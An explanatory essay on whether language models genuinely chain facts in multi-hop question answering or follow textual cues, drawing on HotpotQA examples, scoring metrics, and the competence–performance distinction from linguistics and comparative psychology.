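# Do language models reason over chained facts or follow cues in the text? Competence and performance in multi-hop tests

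## What a multi-hop question is and how it can be answered without the reasoning

Multi-hop question answering is a natural language processing task in which a system must combine two or more facts to answer one question. Researchers use it to test language models, the neural networks behind systems such as GPT and Claude, which learn to predict text by training on very large amounts of it. Each step in answering the question is called a *hop* and needs one fact. In *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022) require every intermediate conclusion to be a necessary premise for the next one, and call the whole sequence a reasoning chain. One of their examples is a question about the national bird of the nation that has a negative carbon footprint, where the nation has to be identified before the bird can be looked up.

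A right answer to a multi-hop question is often weaker evidence of reasoning through the chain than it seems, because a model can answer many of these questions by following a cue in the text or recalling an answer it met in training. Since at least 2019, researchers have argued over how well tests can distinguish these possibilities, and so over what they can infer from a good score about a model's underlying capacity, which linguists call *competence*.

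### One question and its paragraphs

*Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...* (Tang, Ng and Tung, 2020) uses a question that begins "What year did Guns N Roses perform a promo for a movie" and then narrows the movie down to one in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays "a former New York Police detective".

The first hop is to find the Schwarzenegger film with the former New York detective, which is *End of Days*. The second hop is to find the year Guns N' Roses did a promo for it. The answer is 1999, when the band's song "Oh My God" came out on the film's soundtrack. The film's title isn't in the question, but the second hop can't be made without it. An unnamed link like this between the first fact and the second is called the *bridge entity*.

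The question comes from HotpotQA, a collection of about 113,000 questions on Wikipedia articles and one of the most widely used multi-hop tests. In *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) paid crowd workers to write the questions. For a question of this type, a worker saw the opening paragraphs of two articles, one of which linked to the other, and had to write a question that needed both. These two are the *gold paragraphs*. In the usual reading format, the testers add eight *distractors*, paragraphs that do not help with the answer. A search program picks them from Wikipedia because they share words with the question, so they tend to be about similar people and things. The model gets the question and all ten paragraphs, with the paragraphs in shuffled order.

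| Paragraph | What it contains | Role |
|---|---|---|
| *End of Days* (film) | A 1999 film with Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective | Gold, first hop |
| "Oh My God" (song) | A Guns N' Roses song from 1999, on the *End of Days* soundtrack | Gold, second hop |
| *True Lies* (film) | A 1994 action film with Schwarzenegger | Distractor, one of eight |

Not every HotpotQA question has this form. When Yang and colleagues sorted a sample of 100 by hand, 42% required the reader to identify a bridge entity first, and 27% were comparisons, such as whether two rock bands had the same number of members. A comparison requires two facts but has no bridge entity, so the reader can look them up in either order.

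### Scoring an answer

Most of the studies score answers with two measures from *SQuAD* (2016), the paper that introduced an earlier reading test. *Exact match* (EM) is 1 if the model's answer equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. *F1* gives partial credit for shared words. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

Suppose the reference is "1999" and the model replies "in 1999". The strings differ, so EM is 0. For F1 one needs two fractions, which *BOS Summary* (2026) defines as follows. Precision (P) is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the model's answer, here 1/2. Recall (R) is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the reference, here 1/1. Then

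F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = (2 × 1/2 × 1) / (1/2 + 1) = 2/3.

One harmless extra word has lowered the model's F1 by a third and its EM from 1 to 0. If the model had replied "Guns N' Roses performed it in 1999", its precision would be 1/7 and its F1 would be 0.25. Testers average the scores over all questions and report them on a scale of 0 to 1 or 0 to 100.

People lose points in the same way. On SQuAD, one person's answers scored only 77.0% EM and 86.8% F1 against other people's, mostly because some answers included inessential phrases that others left out. So when a model's EM is in the seventies, many of the answers marked wrong may be correct.

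Scores also depend on how much a model writes. A *chain of thought* is a series of reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer. In the example, it might first name the film, then the song, then the year. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave HotpotQA questions to Llama-2-13B, a small open model, with and without a prompt for such steps. With the prompt, F1 fell from 0.508 to 0.479. Recall rose from 0.575 to 0.599, so the right words appeared slightly more often, but precision fell because the model tended to give lengthy explanations. One remedy is to score only the text after the word "Answer:", as *BOS Summary* does.

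Neither EM nor F1 carries any information about how the model got to its answer.

### Three ways to 1999

The intended way to answer the question is to join the two facts, but either gold paragraph is enough on its own. The question starts with "What year" and mentions Guns N' Roses, so a reader can search the ten paragraphs for the band's name and take the year next to it, 1999, without using the clause about Schwarzenegger. A reader who matches only "Schwarzenegger" and "former New York Police" finds the paragraph about the film, which also gives 1999 because the film and the song came out in the same year.

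Tang and colleagues report an example that looks like this behaviour. A model correctly answered the full question with 1999, and they then asked it the two hops as separate questions. It again gave 1999 as the year of the promo for *End of Days*, but it named *True Lies* as the film with the former New York detective. Tang and colleagues suggest that it had found the year by matching the words "Guns N Roses". One example cannot settle that, because a model may read a clause differently when it stands alone. Still, if the model had taken *True Lies* for the film when it answered the full question, it could not have reasoned from there to 1999, because nothing in the paragraphs connects the band with *True Lies*.

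A *shortcut* is a way to reach the right answer without the intended reasoning. Cues such as matching words and the type of the answer make shortcuts possible. If only one of ten paragraphs mentions a bird, a model can answer the question about the national bird without considering carbon. Yang and colleagues knew of this problem when they designed their comparison questions. By their standard, "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" is a poor question because the article on Iron Maiden is enough to answer it. They therefore had workers write some yes/no questions as well, such as whether the two bands come from the same country. Later studies still found that many HotpotQA questions need only one hop.

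The last way to answer without the reasoning is to recall the answer. Language models learn from text that normally includes Wikipedia, so a model may have stored the date of the song, or even the question together with its answer. Recall can also produce a wrong answer. Guns N' Roses had a song in another Schwarzenegger film, *Terminator 2*, in 1991. A model with only a loose association between the band and the actor could well reply "1991", which the clause about the detective rules out.

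### With the text and without it

An *open-book* test supplies the texts the model needs, as the HotpotQA format does. In a *closed-book* test, the model gets only the question and answers from memory. Running the same questions both ways gives a rough idea of how much memory could contribute.

Two models correctly answered about two in five HotpotQA questions without seeing the paragraphs. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LastingBench*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a version of HotpotQA with longer texts. It scored 69% exact match (EM) with the texts and 41% without them. Jenkins, Vinayak and Hu (2026), in *GRASP*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash on HotpotQA without the texts, and it scored 39.5% EM.

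Fang and colleagues interpret such scores as a sign of leakage, meaning that the models' training data included the test data. A model trained on Wikipedia could also have learned both facts separately and combined them from memory, which would be a kind of multi-hop reasoning. On a yes/no question, a guess has an even chance of being right. And answering correctly without the paragraphs doesn't prove that a model relies on memory when it is given them.

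To test that last point, Fang and colleagues kept the texts and changed the questions. In one test they reworded each question without changing its meaning. GPT-4o's score on HotpotQA fell from 0.69 to 0.57 EM. Six of the other eight models also scored lower, but two improved. In another test the new question contradicted the old one, so that the old answer should no longer fit, and the models could reply "I don't know". Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, still gave the old answer 40% of the time, and GPT-4o 18%. Fang and colleagues attribute this to memorised answers, but word matching would produce much the same result, because the old answer was still in the text.

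*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) separates reasoning from recall more cleanly. It replaces the names, dates and numbers in the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles with invented ones, keeping the structure of each text and its questions. Each question concerns a single document, so this is not a multi-hop test in the HotpotQA sense, but many of the questions require inference or arithmetic. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, all nine models did worse on the invented versions, by as much as 15.7%. However, their wrong answers were rarely the real-world ones. Models apparently find it easier to reason about familiar material, and they seem less often to ignore the text and recite a stored answer.

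Test builders can also screen for recall in advance. *RECON* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, put all 1,604 candidate questions to three models closed-book and removed those that at least two answered correctly. Such a filter is specific to the models used, and a later model with more stored knowledge may still answer some of the remaining questions from recall.

### Fine-tuned and prompted models

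Tang and colleagues studied models that had been *fine-tuned* on HotpotQA. In fine-tuning, a model that has finished its general training is trained further on thousands of examples from one dataset, which adjusts its internal weights to fit them. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) argued for prompting instead in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. A *prompted* model's weights don't change. It receives an instruction, either alone (zero-shot) or with worked examples (few-shot, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3), and then the question.

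The difference matters because datasets contain patterns that a model can use as shortcuts. Bhuiya and colleagues cite a popular reading test in which "2" is the right answer to most questions that begin with "How many". Developers usually split a dataset at random into training and test sets, so the pattern appears in both. A fine-tuned model can learn to answer "2" and score well without counting anything. A prompted model has never trained on the dataset, so it should have had no opportunity to learn the pattern. Many people therefore expected the newer models not to rely on dataset cues. Bhuiya and colleagues call this assumption reasonable but note that little research had tested it.

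A zero-shot test is less informative if its data has leaked into training. Popular datasets are on the open web, where developers collect training text. A model that has already read a few thousand HotpotQA questions with their answers may remember particular answers, and it may also have absorbed the dataset's patterns much as a fine-tuned model does. The test is then zero-shot only in the sense that the prompt contains no examples. Brown and colleagues looked for such overlap in 2020. They found that it had a minimal effect on most datasets but could have inflated the results on a few, and they either marked those scores with an asterisk or left them out.

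Worked examples in a prompt can also introduce a cue. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a task in which models judge whether a bet was a good decision. Every example in the prompt was either a good bet that won or a bad bet that lost. The larger models learned to judge new bets by their outcomes and consistently got them wrong.

A model can learn some cues without a leak or a careless prompt. Brown and colleagues expected zero-shot models to avoid misleading correlations "unless they occur very broadly" in the general training text. Word matching is a likely exception, because in ordinary writing the answer to a question very often appears near the question's words. A model could learn to look for a year beside a band's name without having seen HotpotQA.

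## Competence and performance, from linguistics to language models

Noam Chomsky set out the distinction between competence and *performance* in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). For Chomsky, a speaker's competence is an idealised knowledge of the grammar of a language. Performance is what the speaker does with that knowledge on a given occasion, with limited memory and attention. The standard illustration is a sentence with clauses nested inside it:

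- The letter was long.
- The letter the student wrote was long.
- The letter the student the teacher praised wrote was long.

The same rule turns each sentence into the next. It lets a speaker add a clause after a noun to say more about that noun. Most people read the second sentence easily and get lost in the third. But with a pencil and a minute, they can match the nouns to the verbs (the teacher praised, the student wrote, the letter was long) and see that the third sentence is grammatical. Linguists conclude that these readers know the rule but run out of working memory, because they have to remember three nouns before they reach the first verb.

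Some failures come from missing knowledge, and others are slips by someone who has the knowledge. Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) gives an example of each. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the right form but has slipped, while an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin doesn't know the language. A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether someone slipped or never knew, so an observer needs a further test.

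### Fair comparisons between minds

Firestone, a psychologist, borrows that further test from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their favourite toys without apparent concern, but this is weak evidence that they don't know unsupported objects fall, because they have poor control of their hands and would drop things anyway. Psychologists therefore measured how long infants looked at something, which requires no hand control. They showed infants puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The infants looked longer at the floating objects, as if these had violated their expectations.

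The same approach can confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, but this could be because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers placed a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. His vocal tract couldn't explain this, so Firestone thinks it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

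A comparison that allows for such obstacles is *species-fair*, and Firestone wants comparisons between people and machines to meet the same standard. One way to do this is to give people the machine's constraints. Image classifiers sometimes confidently assign a label such as "armadillo" to a picture that looks like noise to a human, but a classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same kind of forced choice in 2019, the participants could guess the machine's labels with high accuracy.

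Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, uses that experiment to argue that critics of neural networks often score them against an inflated idea of human competence. Buckner has called this bias *anthropofabulation* since 2013. In research on apes, the bias led experimenters to overlook how much help their human subjects had. Some tested children on a familiar caregiver's lap but tested chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, explains that a researcher with this bias would expect near-perfect accuracy from a model on a grammar test and disregard the mistakes people make on the same sentences.

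### A definition without knowledge

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance and competence without using the word "knows", which would describe a neural network in human terms. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

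Whether a model counts as competent at multi-hop questions depends on the standard. If the standard were only to answer HotpotQA's questions correctly, a model could largely meet it by matching words. A capacity for multi-hop reasoning has to work on two-fact questions in general, including those where the matching words are in the wrong paragraph. Millière and Rathkopf similarly tie competence to how general and flexible a system's computations are.

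A test score can overstate or understate competence. A student may pass by cheating, or may know the material and fail because of anxiety. Psychologists who study people take both possibilities seriously. According to Millière and Rathkopf, researchers who study language models almost always consider only the first, that a good score may hide a lack of competence. They don't object to that suspicion, which is reasonable when a model finds 1999 by looking for a year next to "Guns N' Roses". They do object to assuming that a failure always shows a lack of competence, an error they call *auxiliary oversight*. This assumption ignores *auxiliary factors*, which affect the score but aren't part of the capacity being tested. They describe three that affect language models: task demands, limits on computation at answer time, and interference between mechanisms.

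### Task demands

A task demand is something a test requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured the effect of one such demand on tests of grammar. In one version of the test, they showed a model a pair of sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and asked it to reply with the number of the more grammatical one. A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, so in the other version they asked no question and checked which sentence the model made more probable.

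Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Models generally scored higher when their probabilities were compared than when they were asked directly. A model could give the right sentence a higher probability but fail to identify it when asked. The gap tended to be larger in smaller models, as they had predicted from work on children, although for grammar the statistical evidence for this trend was weak (p = 0.046).

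Hu and Frank also distinguish a test's demands from the difficulty of the skill it measures. Larger numbers make an arithmetic problem harder, and that difficulty is part of what the tester wants to measure. Turning the problem into a story about shopping adds reading comprehension, which the tester doesn't want to measure, so a child who adds well may fail the story version.

Reducing the demand did not always help. Hu and Frank also used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a coat and a chair cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model has to find the price of the coat. Most people first think of $3, but the answer is $1.50. The larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer even when they didn't have to produce one, and Hu and Frank only compared the probabilities they gave to the right and tempting answers. Their difficulty was evidently not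 with writing the answer down, but they may still have failed because they had to choose without writing out any steps.

A dispute about nested clauses shows how much the conditions of a test can matter. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) gave four versions of GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3, sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red". They stopped before a verb and checked whether the model gave the correct form ("holds") a higher probability than the wrong one ("hold"). Without "near the cabinet", the models made almost no mistakes on this inner verb. With such a phrase, they fell below chance when a singular noun stood between two plural ones, as in "the keys that the man near the cabinets". People also find the inner verb harder than the outer one, but they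 had stayed above chance in an earlier experiment. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models fell short in processing recursive structure.

Andrew Lampinen replied in 2023 to a later paper by the same four researchers. According to Millière and Rathkopf, he noticed that the human subjects had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any that had been tested on people. The examples could have taught the models something new, but the training could have taught the human subjects something too, so this possibility doesn't justify the original comparison. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), a review of work on several language tasks, reports that models now exceed human performance on this kind of agreement.

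Researchers don't always agree on whether a demand is auxiliary. In 2023 Webb and colleagues found that models could match people on letter puzzles of the form "if ABC changes to ABE, what does MNO change to?" Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet, and the models' scores dropped. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models had no general competence for analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled puzzles require counting positions, which language models do badly unless they can run code. People have to count too, but they can look back at the alphabet as they go.

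Millière and Rathkopf offer a criterion for such cases, which starts with identifying the parts and operations that explain the system's success. A failure counts against the competence if it comes from those parts, and has an auxiliary cause if it comes from elsewhere in the system. The criterion is sensible but hard to apply from the outside, because one can't tell from a wrong answer which part produced it. They therefore recommend looking inside the model where possible.

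### Limits on computation at answer time

Working memory limits a reader of nested sentences. The closest equivalent in a language model may be the amount of computation it can do before it has to answer. Nearly all current models are *transformers*, a type of network that passes its input through a fixed series of layers to produce each next word. Theoretical work shows that a single pass through those layers is not enough to solve many problems that require a sequence of steps. A chain of thought gives the model more passes and lets it use what it has already written, much as a pencil and paper would help the reader.

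Developers now train reasoning models to benefit from writing more before they answer. In a 2025 experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues, a model got better at difficult mathematics and science questions when they let it write longer. The weights were the same at every length, so the failures at short lengths were poor evidence that the model lacked the competence.

The additional computation doesn't have to be in words. In *latent reasoning*, a model reasons inside the network without writing out steps. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model, Huginn, that can repeat part of its internal processing as many times as the user chooses. Millière and Rathkopf discuss its behaviour on a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars" for the gap, but after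 more it favoured "glow sticks", the correct answer. Researchers have also tried giving ordinary models meaningless filler tokens to process before they answer.

Easing one limit on a model's performance can add a different demand. When Llama-2-13B wrote out its reasoning steps on HotpotQA, its F1 score fell because its answers became wordier. A tester who looked only at that score would conclude that writing out the steps had made the model worse at multi-hop questions.

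### Interference between mechanisms

A network can also contain one mechanism that solves a task and another that interferes with it. Millière and Rathkopf's example is a small transformer that learns modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which 9 + 5 on a twelve-hour clock is 2. Early in training, the network memorises the sums it has seen. Later it forms a *circuit*, a group of connected parts that together carry out a general method for any sum. But its scores on new sums improve only after training has removed the memorised answers, which interfere with the general method.

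Something similar may happen when large language models answer multi-hop questions, although an experiment on clock arithmetic can't establish that it does. A model might have one mechanism that joins facts and another that picks an answer near words from the question. On most questions, both would produce the same answer. On a question with a misleading match, the word-matching mechanism could determine the output, and the model would give the same wrong answer as one that can't join facts.

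Interference is the hardest of the three factors to handle when models are tested only through their answers, because a tester can change the format and allow more time but cannot directly switch off a competing mechanism. Interference also makes competence less informative in practice. If word matching nearly always overrode the better mechanism, a user would gain little from the model having it.

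### Mechanistic chauvinism

While auxiliary oversight concerns failures, Millière and Rathkopf also describe a bias in how researchers interpret success, which they call *mechanistic chauvinism*. It is the assumption that if a model matches people on a task but does it in a different way, its solution cannot be general. In their example, a system that looks up sums in a giant table is not competent at addition because it cannot give a sum that is not in the table, but a network that has learned a method for adding any two numbers is competent, even if no human would use that method.

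The same applies to multi-hop questions. Asked when Guns N' Roses did a promo for the film with the New York detective, a person would probably identify the film and then look up the year. A network might instead collect every film the band had promoted and discard those without such a detective. This order is unusual, but it uses both facts and would work for other bands and films. Taking the year nearest to the band's name is a shortcut because it leaves out one of the facts and fails when the band promoted two films. The objection isn't that it's unlike human reasoning, since people do it all the time.

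Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they treat those abilities as a template that researchers can revise as they learn how models work, not as a list of requirements. They are answering the objection that human cognition may be the only appropriate yardstick, because humans are the only undisputed example of a mind that works with language and models learn from text that humans wrote. Whether a model has some competence should remain an empirical question. If the definition of a competence included its physical implementation in humans, the definition alone would rule out silicon computers, without any experiment.

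I find no fault in that reply as far as it goes, but it leaves open how much belongs in the definition.

 

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "specificity problem" for the difficulty of deciding how strictly to define a mental state such as belief. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If a definition of belief required that discomfort, a system without feelings could have no beliefs. A very loose definition would count even a chess computer as having beliefs. A definition of multi-hop reasoning can also be too strict or too loose.

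### Where a model's competence might be

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, suggest that a language model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to strings of words, and that its performance is how it behaves when someone prompts it. For instance, to test whether a model has learned that "keys" takes a plural verb, one can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is", or quote that phrase in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. To answer the prompt, the model has to understand a question about language as well as know the grammar.

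Hu and Levy compared the two methods on six models, with four tasks and three styles of prompt. Reading the probabilities directly gave the best results in nearly every case. The less a prompt resembled plain word prediction, the less its results agreed with the direct measurements. They concluded that when a model fails on such a prompt, this does not prove that it lacks the grammar.

The proposal works less well outside grammar. Comparing the probabilities of two sentences that differ by one word isolates a single rule, but the probability a model gives to "1999" after the question about Guns N' Roses combines everything that led to it, including any word matching. The proposal has a difficulty even within grammar. Lakretz and colleagues read the probabilities directly, with no question in the prompt, and their models still failed in a way that Lampinen attributes to missing context. He,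 Nie and colleagues think that tests of a model's outputs may reflect statistical patterns and misrepresent its competence, so in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* they examine the activity of the network's layers.

Some linguists doubt that the distinction applies to a trained network. Hu and Levy quote Roni Katzir, who argued in 2023 that a model's behaviour "directly reflects" its competence. They read him as arguing that the weights and the preceding text completely determine a model's probabilities, and that the model always computes them in full. A person who misreads a sentence can try again with more time, but Katzir wrote that for a language model "further time and resources are of no use". Katzir (2026) still lists competence and performance as one of two architectural considerations in slides on large language models.

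Reasoning models do better when they can write more, which makes the claim about time hard to defend. Katzir could reply that the written steps become part of the text, so the model is performing a new computation on a new input. But that reply doesn't apply to Huginn, which changed its answer after more internal processing even though it received the same sentence about the jars each time.

Millière's doubt is more limited. Linguists attribute many human errors to temporary conditions, such as distraction, which experimenters can control. An unsuitable prompt or a mismatch between the human and machine versions of a test can make a model look worse than it is, but Millière doesn't consider this quite the same thing. The closer analogue is a network with several circuits that compete for control of its output. Such a network has the capacity to do a computation even when its behaviour doesn't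 show it. This would give the distinction a definite meaning for models, but behavioural tests alone could seldom settle whether a failure was one of competence or performance. In a recent textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) similarly count evidence from interventions inside a model as the strongest support for claims about its cognition, and note that such evidence is scarce.

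### Excusing failures and counting them

Bhuiya and colleagues count failures on hard cases against a model, whereas linguists use the distinction to excuse them. They gave models HotpotQA questions with a *plausible wrong path*, meaning linked distractors that look like a chain of reasoning for the question but fail on a detail and lead to a wrong answer. Citing Chomsky, they write that they are looking at competence rather than performance, because a system capable of multi-hop reasoning should show it in edge cases too, as people do. By the same argument, people's trouble with the sentence about the letter, the student and the teacher would mean that English speakers cannot nest clauses.

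Both uses can be right if the failures have different causes. Readers get lost in the nested sentence because of their memory, which isn't part of their grammar. By Millière and Rathkopf's criterion, a wrong path counts against a model only if the failure comes from the process that also produces its right answers on ordinary questions. Suppose a model answers ordinary questions by finding two linked paragraphs that roughly fit. This works until a tester adds a second pair that also fits. The failure then shows how the model normally gets its answers. If instead the model normally joins the facts and checks the details, but a competing mechanism occasionally overrides that process, the same wrong answer is a performance error.

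Extra help should therefore affect performance errors and gaps in competence differently. Readers who stumble on the nested sentence understand it once they have a pencil and some time. If models likewise avoided the wrong path when given clear instructions, a few examples and room for written steps, linguists would attribute their mistakes to performance rather than competence. The argument made by Bhuiya and colleagues therefore requires at least some of the mistakes to persist despite that help.

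Their argument also depends on people doing better under similar conditions. In their user study, people had no difficulty finding the right answers among the real and fake paragraphs. But people miss details in other tasks. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although Noah built the Ark. Grzankowski and colleagues mention that early or smaller language models often gave the same answer. Psychologists don't infer from this Moses illusion that people can't check a name, so a similar lapse in a model doesn't by itself prove that the model can't.

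Finally, attention to detail has to be part of the competence being tested, and for many multi-hop questions it plainly is. Only the clause about the New York detective identifies the film, so a model that ignores it and settles on *True Lies* has not completed the first hop. A model that identifies *End of Days* and then loses track of it among ten paragraphs has made a mistake much more like that of a reader who forgets which noun still needs a verb.

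## The argument for testing models on edge cases

Bhuiya and colleagues designed their plausible wrong paths to detect models that accept paragraphs that only roughly match the question. In the Guns N' Roses example, a tester could invent a film in which Schwarzenegger plays a former Chicago detective, write one paragraph about the film and another about a promo the band did for it in 2003, and put both among the distractors. The invented paragraphs link to each other in the same way as the gold ones. A model that matches only on Schwarzenegger, a detective and a Guns N' Roses promo would find two candidates, because only the words "New York" distinguish the right answer, which is still 1999, from the invented one.

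If the model answers 2003, what follows? Bhuiya and colleagues leave parts of their argument unstated, but it runs roughly like this:

1. A model can answer many ordinary multi-hop questions by following cues, so success on them doesn't show that it joins facts.
2. A system that can join facts does so in unusual cases as well as ordinary ones.
3. A plausible wrong path changes neither the right answer nor the reasoning that leads to it.
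4. People still answer correctly when the wrong path is there.

If a model's score drops a lot when testers add wrong paths, the model was answering at least some of the ordinary questions without joining facts.

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) made an early version of this argument for questions about a single paragraph. One SQuAD question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph names John Elway. Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and a model that had answered correctly switched to Jeff Dean. Adding such sentences lowered the average F1 of sixteen models from 75% to 36%. Jia and Liang called this weakness *overstability*, meaning that the models treated two sentences as equivalent when a small change of wording had completely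 changed the meaning.

### Cues in ordinary questions

The claim about cues has the best support of the four. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) gives the example "In which county is Mark Dismore's birthplace located?" One of the paragraphs supplied with the question described Greenfield, Indiana, as the county seat of Hancock County. A model correctly answered "Hancock County", but when the testers asked for Dismore's place of birth, it replied "Unanswerable". It had apparently matched the word "county" and skipped the first hop.

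*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows why it is difficult to remove such cues from a dataset well enough to trust its ordinary questions. The paper uses a dataset of sentence pairs, in which a model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers commonly check for cues by hiding the first sentence. If a model still does well, the second sentence must contain cues to the answer, and the pairs the model gets wrong are counted as hard.

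Feng and colleagues' model scored 70.1% when it saw only the second sentence of each pair. When they added the last noun of the hidden sentence, it scored 74.6%, which means it solved 15% of the supposedly hard pairs. In one pair, the noun was "camera" and the second sentence was "The young boy is crying". A person can't conclude anything from that, but children near cameras tend to be smiling in this dataset, so "contradiction" is the likely label. Nobody would find this cue by inspecting the pairs one at a time, because the pattern appears only across the whole dataset.

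A tester can't show that a set of ordinary questions is free of shortcuts by ruling out the shortcuts they can think of. This is the main reason to change the questions so that a loose match leads to a different answer.

### Competence in unusual cases

The claim that a capable system copes with unusual cases is harder to defend. Taken strictly, it would mean that a single failure is enough to show that a system lacks the competence being tested, and by that standard nobody would count as competent.

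People make more mistakes on altered questions. Jia and Liang's crowd workers scored 92.6 F1 on the original questions and 79.5 on the altered ones, but most of that drop came from the scoring method, which kept only the worst result from up to five altered versions of each question. If five groups each independently get 5% of questions wrong for unrelated reasons, about 23% of questions will have at least one wrong answer. When Jia and Liang instead added one sentence picked at random, people scored 89.2, a loss of 3.4 points. One of the better models lost 33 points on the same test, falling from 80.0 to 46.9.

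Competence also seems to come in degrees. In Yun and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's answer exactly matched the reference answer on 44% of two-hop questions and 32% of four-hop questions. The longer questions also came with more wrong paths, so length wasn't the only difference. Still, it seems more accurate to say that GPT-4o joins facts less reliably as the chain gets longer than to say that it either can or can't join them.

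A more defensible version of the premise is that a system that joins facts should lose little more accuracy than people do when a wrong path appears. The argument then depends on a fair comparison with people. In Bhuiya and colleagues' check, the participants read only the relevant sentences and chose from a list of answers, which is easier than reading ten paragraphs. Their success shows that the questions could still be answered, but it is weaker evidence of how people would do under the models' conditions.

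### What a wrong path adds

Jia and Liang required that a person would still judge the original answer correct after the change. For SQuAD, they only had to make sure the added sentence didn't contradict that answer. Adding a whole path of paragraphs carries a subtler risk, because those paragraphs can also provide a valid answer to the question.

One of Bhuiya and colleagues' published examples is open to this objection. The question is how many people fit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, "played their home games". To make the wrong path, they changed "home" to "playoff" and had GPT-4 write about playoff games at an invented Maple Leaf Arena, which seats 4,500. But hockey teams normally play some of their playoff games at home. A careful reader could conclude that the team had used two home arenas, and would then have no way to choose between them. Bhuiya and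 colleagues checked for contradictions in all 132 questions in which they had changed an ordinary word rather than a name, and discarded 13. But the passage about the Maple Leaf Arena contradicts nothing in the gold paragraphs, so this check would not necessarily catch it.

A wrong path gives the model more work even when the answer is unambiguous. Bhuiya and colleagues replaced existing distractors with their invented paragraphs, so the model had no more paragraphs to read but had more to reject. Even Yun and colleagues, who favour this kind of test, describe a "cognitive load" in confirming one path while rejecting several others.

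The natural reply is that the question already required the reader to check the clause about New York, so a wrong path adds another film to check but not a different kind of reasoning. This reply works for one or two wrong paths, but it gets weaker as they multiply, because a reader who can check a detail may still lose track after ten candidates.

A test that adds wrong paths can also change other things. Yun and colleagues took questions from MuSiQue, which builds multi-hop questions by joining single-hop ones, and replaced the facts along each chain with invented ones so that a model couldn't recall the answer. Then they added wrong paths. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.1% exact match with the original gold paragraphs, 50.9% with the invented facts, and 47.7% with both the invented facts and the wrong paths. Nearly three quarters of the drop therefore occurred before the wrong paths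 were added.

*REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also rewrote MuSiQue questions with invented facts and wrong paths, but found nearly the reverse. For six older models, the wrong paths accounted for 85.5% of the fall in scores. A likely reason is that Yun and colleagues kept the real names in the question and attached false facts to them, so the text contradicted what a model had learned in training. Tao and colleagues replaced those names too, which left much less to contradict. In either study, a single score on the finished test would not have shown how much of the fall the wrong paths caused.

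### A simple model of guessing

Suppose the premises hold, and a model's score falls from 100% to 80% when a tester adds one wrong path to every question. The model must have been joining facts on fewer than 80% of the questions, because a model that guesses between two paths is right half the time.

Let *r* be the share of questions on which a system joins the facts correctly. On the remaining questions it finds every path that roughly fits, the true one and *k* wrong ones, and picks one at random. Its chance of picking the true path is then 1/(k + 1), and

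accuracy = r + (1 − r)/(k + 1).

With r = 0.6, this is 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.80 for one wrong path and 0.6 + 0.4/3 ≈ 0.73 for two.

| Wrong paths (k) | r = 0 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.92 |

Without wrong paths, all three systems score perfectly, which illustrates the claim about cues numerically. The first wrong path lowers accuracy the most, and each further one lowers it less, because the system has fewer lucky guesses left to lose. However many wrong paths the tester adds, accuracy never falls below *r*.

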